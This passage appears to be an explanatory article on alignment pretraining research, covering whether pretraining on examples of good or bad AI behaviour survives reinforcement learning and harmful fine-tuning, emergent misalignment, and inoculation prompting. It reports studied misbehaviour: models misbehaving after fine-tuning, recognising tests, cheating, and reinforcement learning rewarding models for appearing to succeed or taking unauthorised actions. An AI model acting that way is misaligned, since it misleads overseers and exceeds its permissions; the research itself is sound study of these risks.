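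Rewards for correct maths and code don't depend on what a model would do in a fictional dilemma, so the lasting gap on the original scenarios is expected. Reinforcement learning may have removed the documents' effect on the other tests, where there was no gap, or the documents may never have affected behaviour in those situations. The final scores alone can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI also found that scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, although the training included no safety tasks. Whatever caused the improvement influenced the final behaviour more than the documents did.

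OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the model more aware of how an AI can misbehave, which would explain why bad examples sometimes helped. The documents may also have made the model better at recognising tests. This result doesn't rule out that early intervention can work in general, because other kinds of document, more documents or an earlier start might have had more effect.

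### Where good examples gave no protection

Later training that directly opposes an early disposition is a harder test of whether it survives. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers behind the pretraining experiments, says that good examples in pretraining didn't help in this case. They might have helped by leading the model to treat the risky advice as an exception.

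*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for models of the same size. After harmful fine-tuning, two models pretrained with good examples and one pretrained on ordinary data all misbehaved in 6.6% to 7.3% of responses. The uncertainty ranges lie between 5.3% and 9.0%, so the good examples reduced misbehaviour by a few percentage points at most. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning. The model can then learn to give bad answers when instructed to, with less change to its behaviour when the instruction is absent. This lowered the rate to between 0.2% and 0.3% in all three models, a far larger effect than that of the good examples in pretraining.

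The effect of later training unrelated to good or bad behaviour is less clear. An earlier forum version of the pretraining study, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, described further fine-tuning on multiple-choice and programming questions. Some models seemed to lose the benefit of post-training and make bad choices as often as they had before it. According to a footnote added later, a test with about a hundred times as much data didn't confirm the pattern, and the researchers now think it was mostly noise. Tice and colleagues still report that dispositions from pretraining survive this kind of fine-tuning. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that models tend to return to their early dispositions.

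Geodesic Research, which ran these pretraining experiments, now says that the method isn't a complete solution when models go through commercial post-training. Its main concern is long reinforcement learning on practical tasks, which can reward a model for appearing to succeed or for taking unauthorised actions. A disposition against such behaviour would reduce the model's reward, so training should weaken it. Geodesic reports that others who repeated its method have already seen some deterioration.

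The group is now looking for early training that keeps a model from ever trying these behaviours. This could help, because a policy gradient can't directly strengthen behaviour that the model never samples. But making a behaviour rare may only delay it, as happened with cheating in the earlier toy model.

Geodesic plans to take models that had different early training, most of them based on a 120-billion-parameter model, and train them with the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for practical tasks. The differences between the models should shrink as reinforcement learning continues if good early training only delays bad habits, but last if it prevents them.
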